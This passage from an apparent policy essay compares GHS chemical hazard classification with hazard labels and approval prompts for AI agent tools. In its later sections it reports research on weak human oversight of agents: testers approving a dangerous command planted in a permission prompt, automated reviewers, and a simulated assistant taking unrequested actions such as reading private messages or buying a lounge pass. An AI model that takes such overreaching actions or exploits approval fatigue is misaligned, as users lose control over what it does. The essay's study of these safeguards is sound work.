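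Gaps would also mislead people within one country. If a country adopted only categories 1 and 3, a substance with an LD50 of 200 mg/kg would carry a toxicity warning, while one with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, which is far more toxic, would carry none.

Shared categories work only if the cut-offs are the same. Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparison of Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches to the Implementation*, cite a 2006 finding that a chemical with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg was "harmful" under the European Union's older rules and "non-toxic" under India's. Under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), it belongs in category 3, and any two countries that use that category should label it "toxic if swallowed".

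### National profiles

*What makes the classification different?*, Ketchum's 2020 training course for the consultancy CIRS, lists the profiles of the European Union, China, Japan and South Korea. The table adds the categories in OSHA's rule for American workplaces. The last two columns apply each profile to a substance with an oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg and to a liquid with a flash point of 75°C, which is in category 4 under the full GHS.

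| Adopter | Acute toxicity | Flammable liquids | LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg | Flash point of 75°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GHS | 1–5 | 1–4 | Warning | Warning |
| European Union | 1–4 | 1–3 | None | None |
| US workplaces | 1–4 | 1–4 | None | Warning |
| China | 1–5 | 1–4 | Warning | Warning |
| Japan | 1–4 | 1–4 | None | Warning |
| South Korea | 1–4 | 1–3 | None | None |

All five adopters follow the no-gaps rule, so they differ only in which milder categories they include. Transport rules are similar. They cover all physical hazards and nearly all of their categories, but only the most severe categories of acute toxicity and corrosivity, according to UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021).

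Moving a label from a longer profile to a shorter one requires no new data. A company shipping the 3,000 mg/kg substance from Shanghai to Rotterdam can simply drop the category 5 warning. If it ships the substance the other way, it cannot tell from the European label whether to add the warning. The absence of a toxicity warning could mean an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg, an LD50 of 10,000 mg/kg, or no test at all, so the company has to go back to the data.

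Some adopters have also changed the cut-offs. As of 2019, Australia had its own category for combustible liquids with flash points above 60°C and up to 150°C, according to *Overview of GHS implementations 2019* (2020), a survey by Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. Category 4 of the GHS stops at 93°C, so a liquid with a flash point of 120°C had a category in Australia but not under the GHS.

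For mixtures, the GHS sometimes lets regulators choose between cut-offs. A regulator can require a skin-allergy classification when a mixture contains at least 0.1% of an ingredient known to cause skin allergies, or only when it contains at least 1%. Ketchum lists 0.1% for American workplaces and 1% for the European Union. A glue with 0.5% of such an ingredient would therefore count as a skin sensitiser in Ohio but not in Belgium, even though both regulators had followed the GHS. This assumes that nobody has put the ingredient in a sub-category, since sub-categories have their own cut-offs. Brazil moved from 0.1% to 1% in 2019.

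### Whether choice defeats the purpose

The opponents of 2005 and 2006 can cite the table above as evidence for their position. After two decades of harmonisation, a liquid with a flash point of 75°C needs a flammability warning in Japan but not in South Korea. This is because the two governments chose different building blocks, as the GHS allows, and not because of bad data or careless classifiers.

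A stricter system would plausibly have had fewer adopters, since transport regulators had no use for cancer warnings and many countries were slow to adopt even the flexible version. However, nobody can test this.

Data and judgement now seem to cause more of the disagreement, as Yazid and colleagues concluded after comparing four official lists. Examples from Ketchum support this. The European Union's official entry for ethanol has one hazard statement, for flammability, while Japan's has that statement and seven more. Only one of the seven, for mild eye irritation, belongs to a category that the European Union left out. The other six, which include cancer and harm to reproduction, belong to categories that both use, so the classifiers must have used different evidence or judged it differently.

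Japan's entry for sulphuric acid similarly has six statements that the European one lacks, two of them in categories the European Union does not use. Across both chemicals, the choice of building blocks can explain three of the 13 extra statements. This comparison covers only two chemicals, which a consultant picked to illustrate differences. The European entries are also incomplete by design, because companies have to add some hazards themselves.

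The four-list comparison is also limited because it covered cancer, mutations and reproductive harm, where adopters have less reason to drop a mild category than for acute toxicity. Some other differences arise because countries have different editions of the GHS in force.

Readers can also predict one kind of disagreement more easily than the other. Someone who knows that South Korea stops at category 3 for flammable liquids can predict every difference this will cause, but nobody could predict Japan's cancer warning on ethanol from a list of adopted categories. Letting adopters choose among building blocks therefore seems acceptable for the sake of wider adoption, as long as they publish their profiles and do not change the cut-offs.

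### Profiles for agent tools

The same rules can be tried on the reversibility scale that Waghmare and Sufi use, where R4 is the most severe grade. R0 means "no effect" and corresponds to a chemical that meets none of the criteria, so a vendor would choose among the other four. The no-gaps rule allows four profiles instead of 15:

| Profile | What the vendor labels |
|---|---|
| R4 | Irreversible actions only |
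| R3–R4 | Also actions that are hard to recover from |
| R2–R4 | Also actions that the user can compensate for |
| R1–R4 | Every action with an effect |

A vendor that adopted R2 and R4 would also have to adopt R3. Otherwise, a refund with a small, known cost would carry a label, while a change to someone's access rights (R3) would carry none. A user would reasonably conclude that the access change was safer than the refund.

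A vendor that wants only two settings in its product can keep the R3 and R4 labels and respond to both in the same way, rather than merging them into a new grade called "severe". Other companies' clients could then still tell whether a tool's effects are hard to recover from or irreversible.

Vendors could choose among hazard classes more freely. The maker of a coding agent might adopt the classes for loss of data and change of access but leave out physical effects, just as transport regulators leave out cancer. But a vendor can benefit from leaving out a class in a way that a government usually can't, since the government isn't selling the chemical. For example, a vendor that left out the disclosure class would have fewer prompts in its own product. A common minimum for each type of product, such as coding agents or office assistants, would therefore be more useful here than it has been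 for chemicals.

If a vendor adopts only R3–R4, a missing label on a calendar tool in its directory is ambiguous. Someone may have classified the tool as R2 or milder, or nobody may have looked at it. The second explanation will often be true for agent tools, because so many have no annotations at all. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unclassified tool as R4, the most severe class, unless trusted annotations support another label. Their client would therefore treat the calendar tool as R4 even if the vendor had left it unlabeled because it was R2 or milder.

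The vendor can prevent this confusion by adding an explicit label for "classified, below R3" and publishing its profile in a machine-readable form. A blank would then always mean that nobody had classified the tool. A client with a longer profile could treat "below R3" as R2, the worst grade the label allows, which is cautious but much less so than assuming R4.

Toolmakers could avoid most of the problem by classifying against the full scale and letting each client ignore the grades it does not use. Chemical companies can't do this as freely, because they print labels for people, who can be distracted by warnings they don't need. A program can easily skip a field. Classifying against the full scale is more work for toolmakers, though, many of whom have not filled in the four hints that already exist.

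The no-gaps rule assumes that everyone agrees which grades are worse. This is mostly true of R0 to R4, but not of the A1 to A12 classes for financial firms, which rank blocking a card (A8) above emailing a customer (A7), even though the email is harder to undo. A bank that adopted only A8 and above would follow the rule but have no label for the email. Neither scale covers whether a tool returns private data, so that would need a separate statement, like the GHS category for effects on breastfed babies.

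### Crosswalks between vocabularies

Profiles help only if vendors share a taxonomy. Vendors that use different taxonomies need a crosswalk, a table for translating labels from one vocabulary into another.

Pesticide regulators faced this problem when the GHS arrived. The World Health Organization (WHO) had published its own pesticide hazard classes since 1978, ranging from "extremely hazardous" to "slightly hazardous". In 2006 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) told the sub-committee that most countries in its survey still relied on guidance from FAO and WHO, particularly WHO's classes. FAO's experts recommended including both classifications in its labelling guidelines during the transition, according to the United Nations report. WHO later added a column to its pesticide list showing each active ingredient's GHS acute toxicity hazard, according to UNITAR.

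WHO's column translates one pesticide at a time. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a general crosswalk instead, which converts any tool's Model Context Protocol (MCP) hints into a reversibility class. It applies these steps in order:

1. A read-only tool is R0.
2. Any other open-world tool is R4.
3. Any other non-destructive tool is R1.
4. Any remaining tool, which must be destructive and closed-world, is R3.

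When a hint is missing, the protocol's default applies. The researchers compared the results with their own registry for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. Each row below shows how the crosswalk translated the tools in one registry class.

| Registry class | To R0 | To R1 | To R2 | To R3 | To R4 | Share matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 92% |
| R1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 25% |
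| R2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 8% |
| R4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 73 | 74% |

The labels differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The translated label was more severe for 85 of them and less severe for 33. The overall match of 75% overstates how well the crosswalk works, because 280 of the 363 matches are R0 tools. In the three middle classes, only 10 of 80 tools matched. Cohen's kappa is about 0.55.

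The table maps no combination of hints to R2, so it gave all 13 R2 tools another label. A better-designed table could assign R2, but only by guesswork, because none of the four hints records whether the user can compensate for an action.

Many of the differences would not affect users. A client that requires approval for tools rated R2 or higher will ask about an R3 tool even if the crosswalk has turned it into R4. But 61 tools crossed the approval threshold. Compared with the registry labels, the translated labels would add an approval prompt for 41 of them and remove one for the other 20.

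The designer of a crosswalk can trade missing prompts for extra ones. If step 3 produced R2 instead of R1, missing prompts would fall from 20 to 10 and extra prompts would rise from 41 to 49. This seems worthwhile if a missed warning does more harm than an interruption. The ten remaining missing prompts are for tools that have a read-only hint but an R4 label in the registry, and a client could catch them only by not relying on the hint.

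These figures measure disagreement, not error, because the registry labels are drafts, and in his review Sufi disagreed with about half of those he rated. Waghmare and Sufi wrote both the crosswalk and the registry, so another team could get quite different counts from the same tools.

A crosswalk also carries over every disagreement about what the original terms mean. A tool that adds a note to a customer's record is translated to R4 if its developer reads "open-world" as Outreach does, but to R1 if the developer follows OpenAI's definition. The translated labels don't show that this three-grade difference comes from the definition.

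A crosswalk is best used as a fallback for tools that nobody has classified directly. Waghmare and Sufi use theirs this way, giving priority to registry entries and translating hints only from trusted sources. A client should also record which labels are translations, because repeated translation can lower a tool's hazard rating. For example, a tool that permanently deletes local files is R4 in the registry. That rating translates into the hints "destructive" and "closed-world", which translate back to R3.

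## What people and programs do with a label

Classifying a tool as R3 and communicating that classification to whoever has to act on it are separate tasks. The communication needs its own design because a program choosing whether to interrupt someone, a user reading a prompt and an auditor checking a complaint all need different amounts of detail. The GHS separates the two tasks by having the manufacturer classify the product first, then using the resulting category to determine the wording of the label.

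### The GHS label and data sheet

UNITAR describes four elements that carry the hazard information on a GHS label:

- **Pictogram:** one of nine black symbols in a red diamond, such as a flame.
- **Signal word:** "Danger" for more severe hazards, "Warning" for less severe ones, and nothing for some of the mildest.
- **Hazard statement:** a set phrase for each class and category, such as "Toxic if swallowed".
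- **Precautionary statement:** advice on prevention, accidents, storage or disposal.

The manufacturer looks up the first three in a table instead of writing them. It can add its own text, as long as that text doesn't cast doubt on the standard warnings.

A label has less detail than the classification behind it. Categories 1 and 2 for acute oral toxicity have the same symbol, signal word and phrase ("Fatal if swallowed"), although their upper limits differ tenfold. Someone about to open a drum of either should take the same care. When a product has several hazards, "Danger" replaces "Warning" and a skull and crossbones replaces an exclamation mark, but the label keeps every hazard statement, so readers can see the worst hazard at a glance and still find the others.

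The rest goes in the safety data sheet, which has 16 sections. The last column is an interpretation.

| Sections | Contents | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Identification; hazards | Everyone |
| 3 | Ingredients | Classifiers, poison centres |
| 4–6 | First aid; firefighting; spills | Emergency responders |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage; exposure limits and protective equipment | Employers |
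| 9–12 | Physical and chemical properties; stability and reactivity; toxicology; ecology | Specialists |
| 13–15 | Disposal; transport; regulation | Waste firms, hauliers, compliance staff |
| 16 | Other information, including revisions | Anyone checking whether the sheet is current |

### How well people understand the symbols

For *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023) tested 68 cleaners at four hospitals in Tehran. *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices* covers 608 hospital workers. The table gives the share who knew each symbol.

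| Symbol | 68 cleaners | 608 hospital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Acutely toxic | 77.9% | About half |
| Oxidiser | 51.5% | 17.3% |
| Gas under pressure | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| Irritant | 25.0% | 7.9% |

Only two of the nine GHS symbols in the Tehran study, for flammability and environmental harm, reached the 85% comprehension that an American standard requires. Six would pass the international standard's 67%. The cleaners saw a written meaning beside each symbol, which probably made the task easier than recalling the meaning. The two lowest figures are doubtful, because the counts for the four hospitals add up to 44% for each of those symbols, though 44% is still far below either standard.

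Both groups did best with the flame and worst with the irritant symbol, an exclamation mark that does not show the kind of harm. In the larger study, workers with safety training knew significantly more symbols. Adding words does not fully solve the problem. *Children and Parents' Awareness Regarding Potential Hazards*, a survey of 575 people in Greece, found that respondents understood hazard and precautionary statements very poorly. About 20% could not tell the symbols for severe poisoning from those for milder hazards such as skin irritation.

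### When the first reader is a program

A client usually reads an agent tool's label before any person does, and often no person reads it at all. In July 2026 OpenAI added a "writes" mode to Codex. *The Writes Mode* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, sets out how the mode handles a call to a connected tool:

1. If the tool has the destructive hint, Codex asks the user.
2. Otherwise, if it has the read-only hint, Codex runs the call.
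3. In all other cases, Codex asks.

An unlabelled tool therefore causes a prompt in this setting, but according to the same post, it runs without one in Codex's older "auto" mode.

A program won't mistake a flame symbol for a skull, but it can't work out what an unfamiliar symbol means or ask a colleague. Labels for programs therefore need a fixed list of values and an agreed response when a value is missing.

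Labels also must not contradict each other. Codex checks for the destructive hint first because a toolmaker can mark the same tool both destructive and read-only. The data company Databricks avoids this in its own toolkit by replacing the two flags with one field, "effect", whose values include "write", "update" and "destructive", according to its *Interface* documentation. The field determines both whether the software asks for approval and how the approval card looks, so the program and the person work from the same classification.

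### Five questions for a new label

The Model Context Protocol maintainers put five questions to anyone proposing an annotation:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful only if the client trusts the server?
3. Could the toolmaker put it in `_meta`, the field for a company's own labels, instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about tools used together?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

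The first matters most, since a label that doesn't change any client's behaviour probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of a governance proposal because he could not see "how a client would behave differently".

The table tries the questions on three illustrative labels.

| Question | "Can return private data" | "User can undo for 30 days" | "High risk" |
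|---|---|---|---|
| Client behaviour | Ask before later calls that send data out | Run the call, then offer an undo button with a date | Ask first, as for "destructive" |
| Needs trust? | Only when the answer is "no" | Yes | No, since a false warning only adds a prompt |
| `_meta` instead? | No, because other companies' clients need it | Suitable for a trial | Yes |
| Helps with combinations? | Yes, this is its main use | Slightly, since another tool might empty the recycle bin | No |
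| Hint or contract? | Hint | Contract, if the client skips a prompt because of it | Hint |

The private-data label works well. The undo label is promising, but a client should rely on it only if the storage service enforces the 30-day period. The "high risk" label gives a client no useful information, because it leads to the same prompt as an existing hint and doesn't identify the harm.

Read strictly, the first question would reject some good labels only because they are not yet widely used. Client developers have little reason to build a response to a label that few tools carry, and toolmakers have little reason to supply a label that no client uses. A strict reading would also exclude facts that help only people, such as who tested a tool and how to reverse a mistake, but those facts suit a data sheet better than a label.

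### What users see

In March 2026, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. The closest thing to a filter was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on. There seems to be no newer public figure.

Approval prompts show signs of change, not all of them encouraging. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported that the details of ChatGPT's approval prompts showed a "write" badge for tools they had marked read-only. ChatGPT was evidently displaying a label other than the one the toolmakers had supplied.

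Even a correctly displayed read-only hint would not show whether an action exposes sensitive data, which users also care about. Opening a payroll spreadsheet, for example, is read-only but exposes sensitive data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about agents' permission requests that 107 software practitioners answered. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

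### How often people approve without reading

About 48% of those practitioners said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and observed behaviour looks worse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject many more plans, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

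Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

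The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The rate may well be higher for developers protecting their own work. The decline over a session is still consistent with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

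Clearer labels might be expected to help, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found otherwise. The study had 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four plain-language consequences, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. (A third group had an automated reviewer.)

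The group with rules set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. It then approved more of the unrequested actions than the group that saw every prompt.

| Unrequested action | Approved by group asked about everything | Approved by group with rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
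| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

The last column exaggerates the difference, because people who chose "never" saw no prompt and so weren't counted. But the group with rules also did worse overall, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, against 60% in the other group. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake. Yan also recruited some of the group with rules separately, after random assignment had ended.

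Naming the consequence in plain words evidently doesn't make people careful. A label probably does more good by helping the client avoid needless prompts, which gives the user less reason to stop reading the rest.

The remaining prompts should describe the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' trouble with files, and attributes 80 partly to users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 to uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

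Labels could still be useful when an automated reviewer judges each call as it comes. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Reviewers also need context, and Anthropic improved its own mainly by providing more of it, such as whether a code repository is public. When a tool runs on another company's server and the reviewer can't see its code, a label could supply some of that context.

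### A label and a data sheet for a refund

Suppose a payment company offers a tool called `refund_payment`. All the details below are invented. The label contains only what a client can act on:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Effect | Financial transfer |
| Category | R3, hard to recover |
| Limit | $100 per refund, $1,000 per day |
| Cancellation | `cancel_refund`, within 2 hours |
| Data sheet | Link, for version 2.3 of the tool |

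The client can combine these values with the arguments of a call to write the user's prompt: "Refund $80 to Maria Ortiz? You can cancel for two hours. After that, she would have to agree to pay it back." The user doesn't need to know what R3 means. Standard phrases for each effect and category, like the GHS hazard statements, would prevent a toolmaker from softening the warning.

The data sheet is for people with more time or a specific problem.

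| Section | Entry | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `refund_payment`, version 2.3, with the maker's support address | Everyone |
| Effects | Moves money to the original payer; also emails a receipt, which nobody can recall | Administrator |
| Reason for category | After two hours, recovery depends on the customer's consent | Administrator, classifier |
| Recovery route | Within two hours, call `cancel_refund` with the refund number; later, send the customer a new invoice | Support staff |
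| Time limit | Two hours from when the service accepts the request, including at weekends | Support staff |
| Repeated calls | The service rejects a second refund with the same reference | Client developer |
| Evidence | On a test account, the service refused a $101 refund, reversed one after 1 hour 55 minutes and refused to reverse one after 2 hours 5 minutes | Auditor |
| Not tested | Refunds in foreign currencies | Auditor |
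| Revision | Date of the last test and what has changed since | Auditor |

Refunds are in category R3 even though they are easy to cancel at first, because an agent may issue a wrong one overnight and nobody may notice until morning. A firm with staff on duty around the clock could reasonably allow small refunds without a confirmation prompt and check them every hour. To decide that, it would need to know the time limit for cancellation, which the category alone doesn't provide.

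Few toolmakers would write a sheet like this for every tool, but they could reserve it for tools that can do serious harm. Most R0 tools would need only the short label, with a statement about private data.

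## Changing the taxonomy: new editions and classes added by one party

A toolmaker updates a data sheet when the tool changes, but the taxonomy behind the label also changes, and its users don't all adopt the new version at once. Chemical regulators have faced this problem when countries adopted new editions of the UN's GHS years apart, and when one large adopter added classes that nobody else had.

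### The two-year cycle and the lag behind it

The UN sub-committee of experts works in two-year cycles, normally meeting in Geneva each July and December. At the end of each cycle, the UN publishes a list of agreed amendments, and a revised edition follows the next year. The eleventh edition, which incorporates the amendments from 2023 and 2024, came out on 12 September 2025, according to Trace One's *Europe*.

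Much of a new edition is clarification. The eleventh edition added a category for chemicals that contribute to global warming, but it also clarified the criteria for aerosols, gave guidance on classifying skin allergens without animal tests, and reworded advice about getting medical help.

Countries adopt editions late and often skip some. OSHA aligned its rule for American workplaces with the third edition in 2012, then primarily with the seventh in an update published on 20 May 2024 (OSHA, 2024). By then the seventh edition was about seven years old and the tenth was already out. The table includes other adopters, taken from the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025).

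| Adopter | Change of edition |
|---|---|
| US workplaces | Third to seventh, from July 2024 |
| Australian workplaces | Third to seventh, complete on 1 January 2023 |
| Canadian workplaces | Fifth to seventh, with parts of the eighth; transition ended in December 2025 |
| South African workplaces | Rules under review in 2025 for alignment with the tenth |
| International transport of dangerous goods | Provisions of the tenth, from 2025 |

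Transport adopts new editions much faster than the other sectors because the main rules for sea, air, road and rail all follow one set of UN model regulations. When the UN regulations change, the other rules follow on a schedule. In the other sectors, each government has to amend many separate laws. Vendors of agent tools could probably keep up with changes more easily if their documentation referred to a shared definition instead of restating it in their own words.

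The European Union is now catching up. On 17 August 2026 it notified the World Trade Organization of a draft amendment to its CLP Regulation. Moseley's *EU CLP Update* (2026) describes the draft as integrating the eighth to eleventh editions, but SGS's *EU Plans to Revise CLP Regulation on Substances and Mixtures* (2026) specifies that it implements only part of the eleventh. Lisam's *CLP* (2026) explains that the EU included that part early to avoid revising the same provisions twice in a short period.

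Comments on the draft closed on 16 October 2026, and the European Commission planned to adopt it before the end of the year. The new rules would become mandatory 24 months after they enter into force, or after 48 months for products already on the market. If they entered into force in January 2027, some products could keep their old labels until January 2031. The UN would have published the twelfth and thirteenth editions by then if it kept to its usual schedule.

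### One exported product under two editions

The edition makes little difference for many products. For example, a laboratory chemical that is fatal if swallowed, made in Ohio and sold in Rotterdam, has the same category, symbol and main warning under the seventh and tenth editions, because the cut-offs for oral toxicity have not changed since at least 2009.

The change to first-aid advice is different, because someone who reads the old advice is unlikely to come to harm from it. The GHS gives each standard phrase a code that starts with H for a hazard or P for a precaution. ChemRadar's *EU Notifies WTO of Major CLP Regulation Revision Draft* (2026) reports that the EU would replace codes P310 to P315 with P316 to P319. Labels that now carry the advice to call a poison centre or doctor at once (P310) would instead carry the advice to get emergency medical help immediately (P316). Manufacturers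 would have to redesign those labels.

Explosives are a harder case. Up to the eighth edition, classifiers called an explosive "unstable" or put it in one of six divisions. The ninth edition replaced this scheme with two new categories, according to the compliance company 3E. The EU draft adopts the change, deleting five hazard statements, adding three, and creating a sub-category, 2C, whose symbol is an exclamation mark instead of an exploding bomb. The same product could therefore carry an exploding bomb in Ohio and an exclamation mark in Rotterdam, and a warehouse worker could reasonably conclude that the one in Rotterdam was safer.

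Both labels could also appear in the same European warehouse. Suppliers may apply the new rules before they become mandatory, while their competitors may keep selling old stock for years afterwards.

### The classes that the European Union added

When two countries use different editions, the difference lasts only until the slower one adopts the newer edition, but when one party adds a class that is in no edition, the difference has no such end date. The European Commission adopted four such classes in December 2022, and they became law in 2023.

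| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Endocrine disruption, human health | Substances that alter the hormone system and so cause harm to people |
| Endocrine disruption, environment | The same for animal populations |
| PBT and vPvB | Substances that break down slowly and build up in living things |
| PMT and vPvM | Substances that break down slowly and travel easily in water |

(The letters stand for persistent, bioaccumulative, mobile and toxic, and "v" for "very". The British government counts six classes because it treats each half of the last two rows as a separate class.)

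In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023), the European Commission links endocrine disruption to birth defects, cancer, diabetes, obesity and other disorders. It wanted one legally binding way to identify endocrine disruption across all EU legislation, since only pesticides and biocides had such criteria. For the persistent substances, it argues mainly that exposure is hard to reverse. Concentrations in the environment do not readily fall when emissions do, and some mobile substances get through even advanced drinking-water treatment.

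To put a substance in the more severe category for endocrine disruption, a classifier needs evidence of three things:

1. The substance acts on the hormone system.
2. It has an adverse effect on an intact organism or its offspring.
3. There is a biologically plausible link between the two.

If the evidence is weaker, the substance goes in the category for "suspected" disruptors. A mixture goes in the more severe category if it contains at least 0.1% of a substance in that category, and in the "suspected" category if it contains at least 1% of a suspected disruptor.

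The Commission tried to keep its additions separate from the shared system. The new warnings have codes beginning with EUH, so they can't collide with a future UN code. The Commission also gave the new classes no symbols, reasoning that reusing an existing symbol could interfere with its current meaning and that the UN should agree on any new symbol first.

### The objection from industry

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) objected mainly to the procedure. It argues that a country that implements the GHS commits to proposing changes through the UN first, whereas the EU brought its classes to the sub-committee only when they were nearly final. ICCA fears that other governments will do the same. It also points out that EU laws on particular products refer automatically to the CLP classes, so a new class can lead to restrictions that go far beyond labelling. It would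 accept a new class if the criteria served a protective purpose, were based on sound science and the sub-committee agreed to them.

ICCA speaks for the companies that would pay for the new labels, but its complaint about exporters seems right. The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Initiative for New Hazard Classes Under CLP* also predicts that the discrepancy with the GHS will affect companies outside the EU. Adding a class costs exporters more than omitting one, because they have to evaluate their products for a property that their home regulator may never have asked about, rather than just drop a warning.

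The objection is weaker for people who read labels. The Commission added its classes without changing the cut-offs for the shared classes, so a reader in Brazil who picks up a European bottle finds the usual GHS warnings and one extra sentence. Adding classes this way damages a shared vocabulary much less than redefining "toxic" would.

Requiring the UN's agreement first would also have meant a long wait. The sub-committee is still deciding whether it needs a class for endocrine disruption. If it started and finished the work in its 2027–2028 cycle, the class would appear in an edition published in 2029. The EU's duty to classify substances for endocrine disruption began on 1 May 2025 for new substances and on 1 November 2026 for those already on sale. For new mixtures, the duty began on 1 May 2026, and existing mixtures have until 1 May 2028, according to MSDS-Europe's *CLP 2026*.

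The EU has also had delays. The Commission had until 11 June 2026 to transfer endocrine disruptors and persistent substances already identified under other EU laws to its binding list. Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* reports that the Commission missed the deadline. The Commission then opened a consultation on the transfer, with a closing date of 24 November, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen* (2026).

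Meanwhile, the classes are spreading without a UN decision. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply the EU's chemical legislation, and Switzerland keeps its own in line with it. On 26 October 2026, a minister said that Britain's safety regulator intends to adopt the classes too, after a public consultation, to keep rules consistent between Great Britain and Northern Ireland (UK Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026). If enough countries follow, the UN may either accept criteria it did not write or publish different ones that force these countries to relabel.

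### Whether the existing classes already cover the hazard

Endocrine disruption can contribute to reproductive harm and organ damage, and the GHS already has classes for both. A separate class might therefore count the same harm twice. Under the EU criteria, for example, a classifier may use the same study for both an endocrine and a reproductive classification. The class also combines a mechanism (acting on hormones) with an effect, which the other GHS health classes mostly do not do.

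The OECD's earlier *Report on the State of the Science to Address Endocrine Disrupters* reviewed methods for identifying these substances under the GHS but reached no consensus, and reported a "diversity of expert views".

A UN working group is now testing the question on actual substances. HEJSupport (2026), a campaign group that attended the working group's meeting on 20 May 2026, describes the plan:

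1. EU experts, led on this topic by the Netherlands, choose a representative subset from more than 600 substances that an earlier project analysed.
2. EU and US experts exchange lists of candidates.
3. They check whether the existing GHS classes sufficiently capture the endocrine effects of each substance.
4. If they find a gap, they can send the sub-committee a paper by the end of 2026 proposing further work for 2027 and 2028.

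The choice of substances could decide the result. The Netherlands wants to avoid including too many that already carry severe warnings, such as those for cancer or reproductive harm. Participants from the United States, Canada and ICCA questioned the selection method, and some comments at the meeting stressed including such substances where relevant. The fewer of them the sample contains, the larger the gap will tend to be, because the experts will have removed more of the cases that existing classes cover. The experts could avoid much of this dispute by also reporting how many of the original 600 substances have no severe classification.

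In May the group was still at an early stage of the work, which it called "gap analysis". The sub-committee seems not to have published a decision on endocrine disruption from its July 2026 session. The UN is also reviewing persistence and mobility, according to the Economic and Social Council's fact sheet *Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods*.

### How a new term gets into MCP

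MCP has a more orderly process for additions, at least in principle. A company that has tried out a private label in the `_meta` field, under a key such as `com.example/returns-private-data`, can write a formal proposal, called a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The interest group on tool annotations discusses the proposals and makes recommendations but can't change the specification.

Like the letters EUH, the domain name in the key marks a label as one party's addition, so two vendors can define "sensitive" differently without either definition overwriting the other. A person can read an unfamiliar European warning because it is a sentence, but another company's client will ignore a key it has never seen. Private labels therefore add little confusion, but they also give no protection to users of other companies' clients. The risk is that a toolmaker will put its only warning in the private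 field and set the standard hint to "not destructive". A sensible rule would let private labels add to a standard warning but never replace it.

The statuses below come from the Model Context Protocol maintainers' March 2026 post and the interest group's charter of 20 April 2026.

| Proposal | Number | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and sensitivity annotations | 1913 | Draft, April |
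| Comprehensive tool annotations | 1984 | Draft, April |
| Tool resolution (checks before a call) | 1862 | Draft, April |
| Model preferences for tools | 2417 | Draft, April |
| `unsafeOutputHint` | 1561 | Proposal, March |
| `secretHint` | 1560 | Proposal, March |
| `trustedHint` | 1487 | Proposal, March |

The work on trust and sensitivity probably has the strongest case, since GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after finding gaps while running the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in their own products. Even so, the July 2026 revision of the protocol left the list of behaviour hints unchanged. The MCP charter also leaves open the more basic question of whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that others can extend.

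A proposal can also be accepted in a different form. Developers proposed a `taskHint` annotation, but the maintainers moved the information to a separate field for how a tool runs, reasoning that it did not describe the tool's behaviour.

Waiting to add a class to the standard also creates extra work. If several vendors each ship a private label for confidential data before the standard has one, toolmakers will have to fill in all of them, and someone will later have to translate each one to the standard term. The maintainers could reduce this work by publishing an early definition, marked as provisional, for vendors to use under their own names.

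### Five rules for new editions

The chemical record and the first two years of MCP hints suggest five rules for anyone who publishes a taxonomy in editions.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Give each class and category a permanent code, separate from its name | Software that looks for "hazardous to the ozone layer" finds nothing after the experts rename the class |
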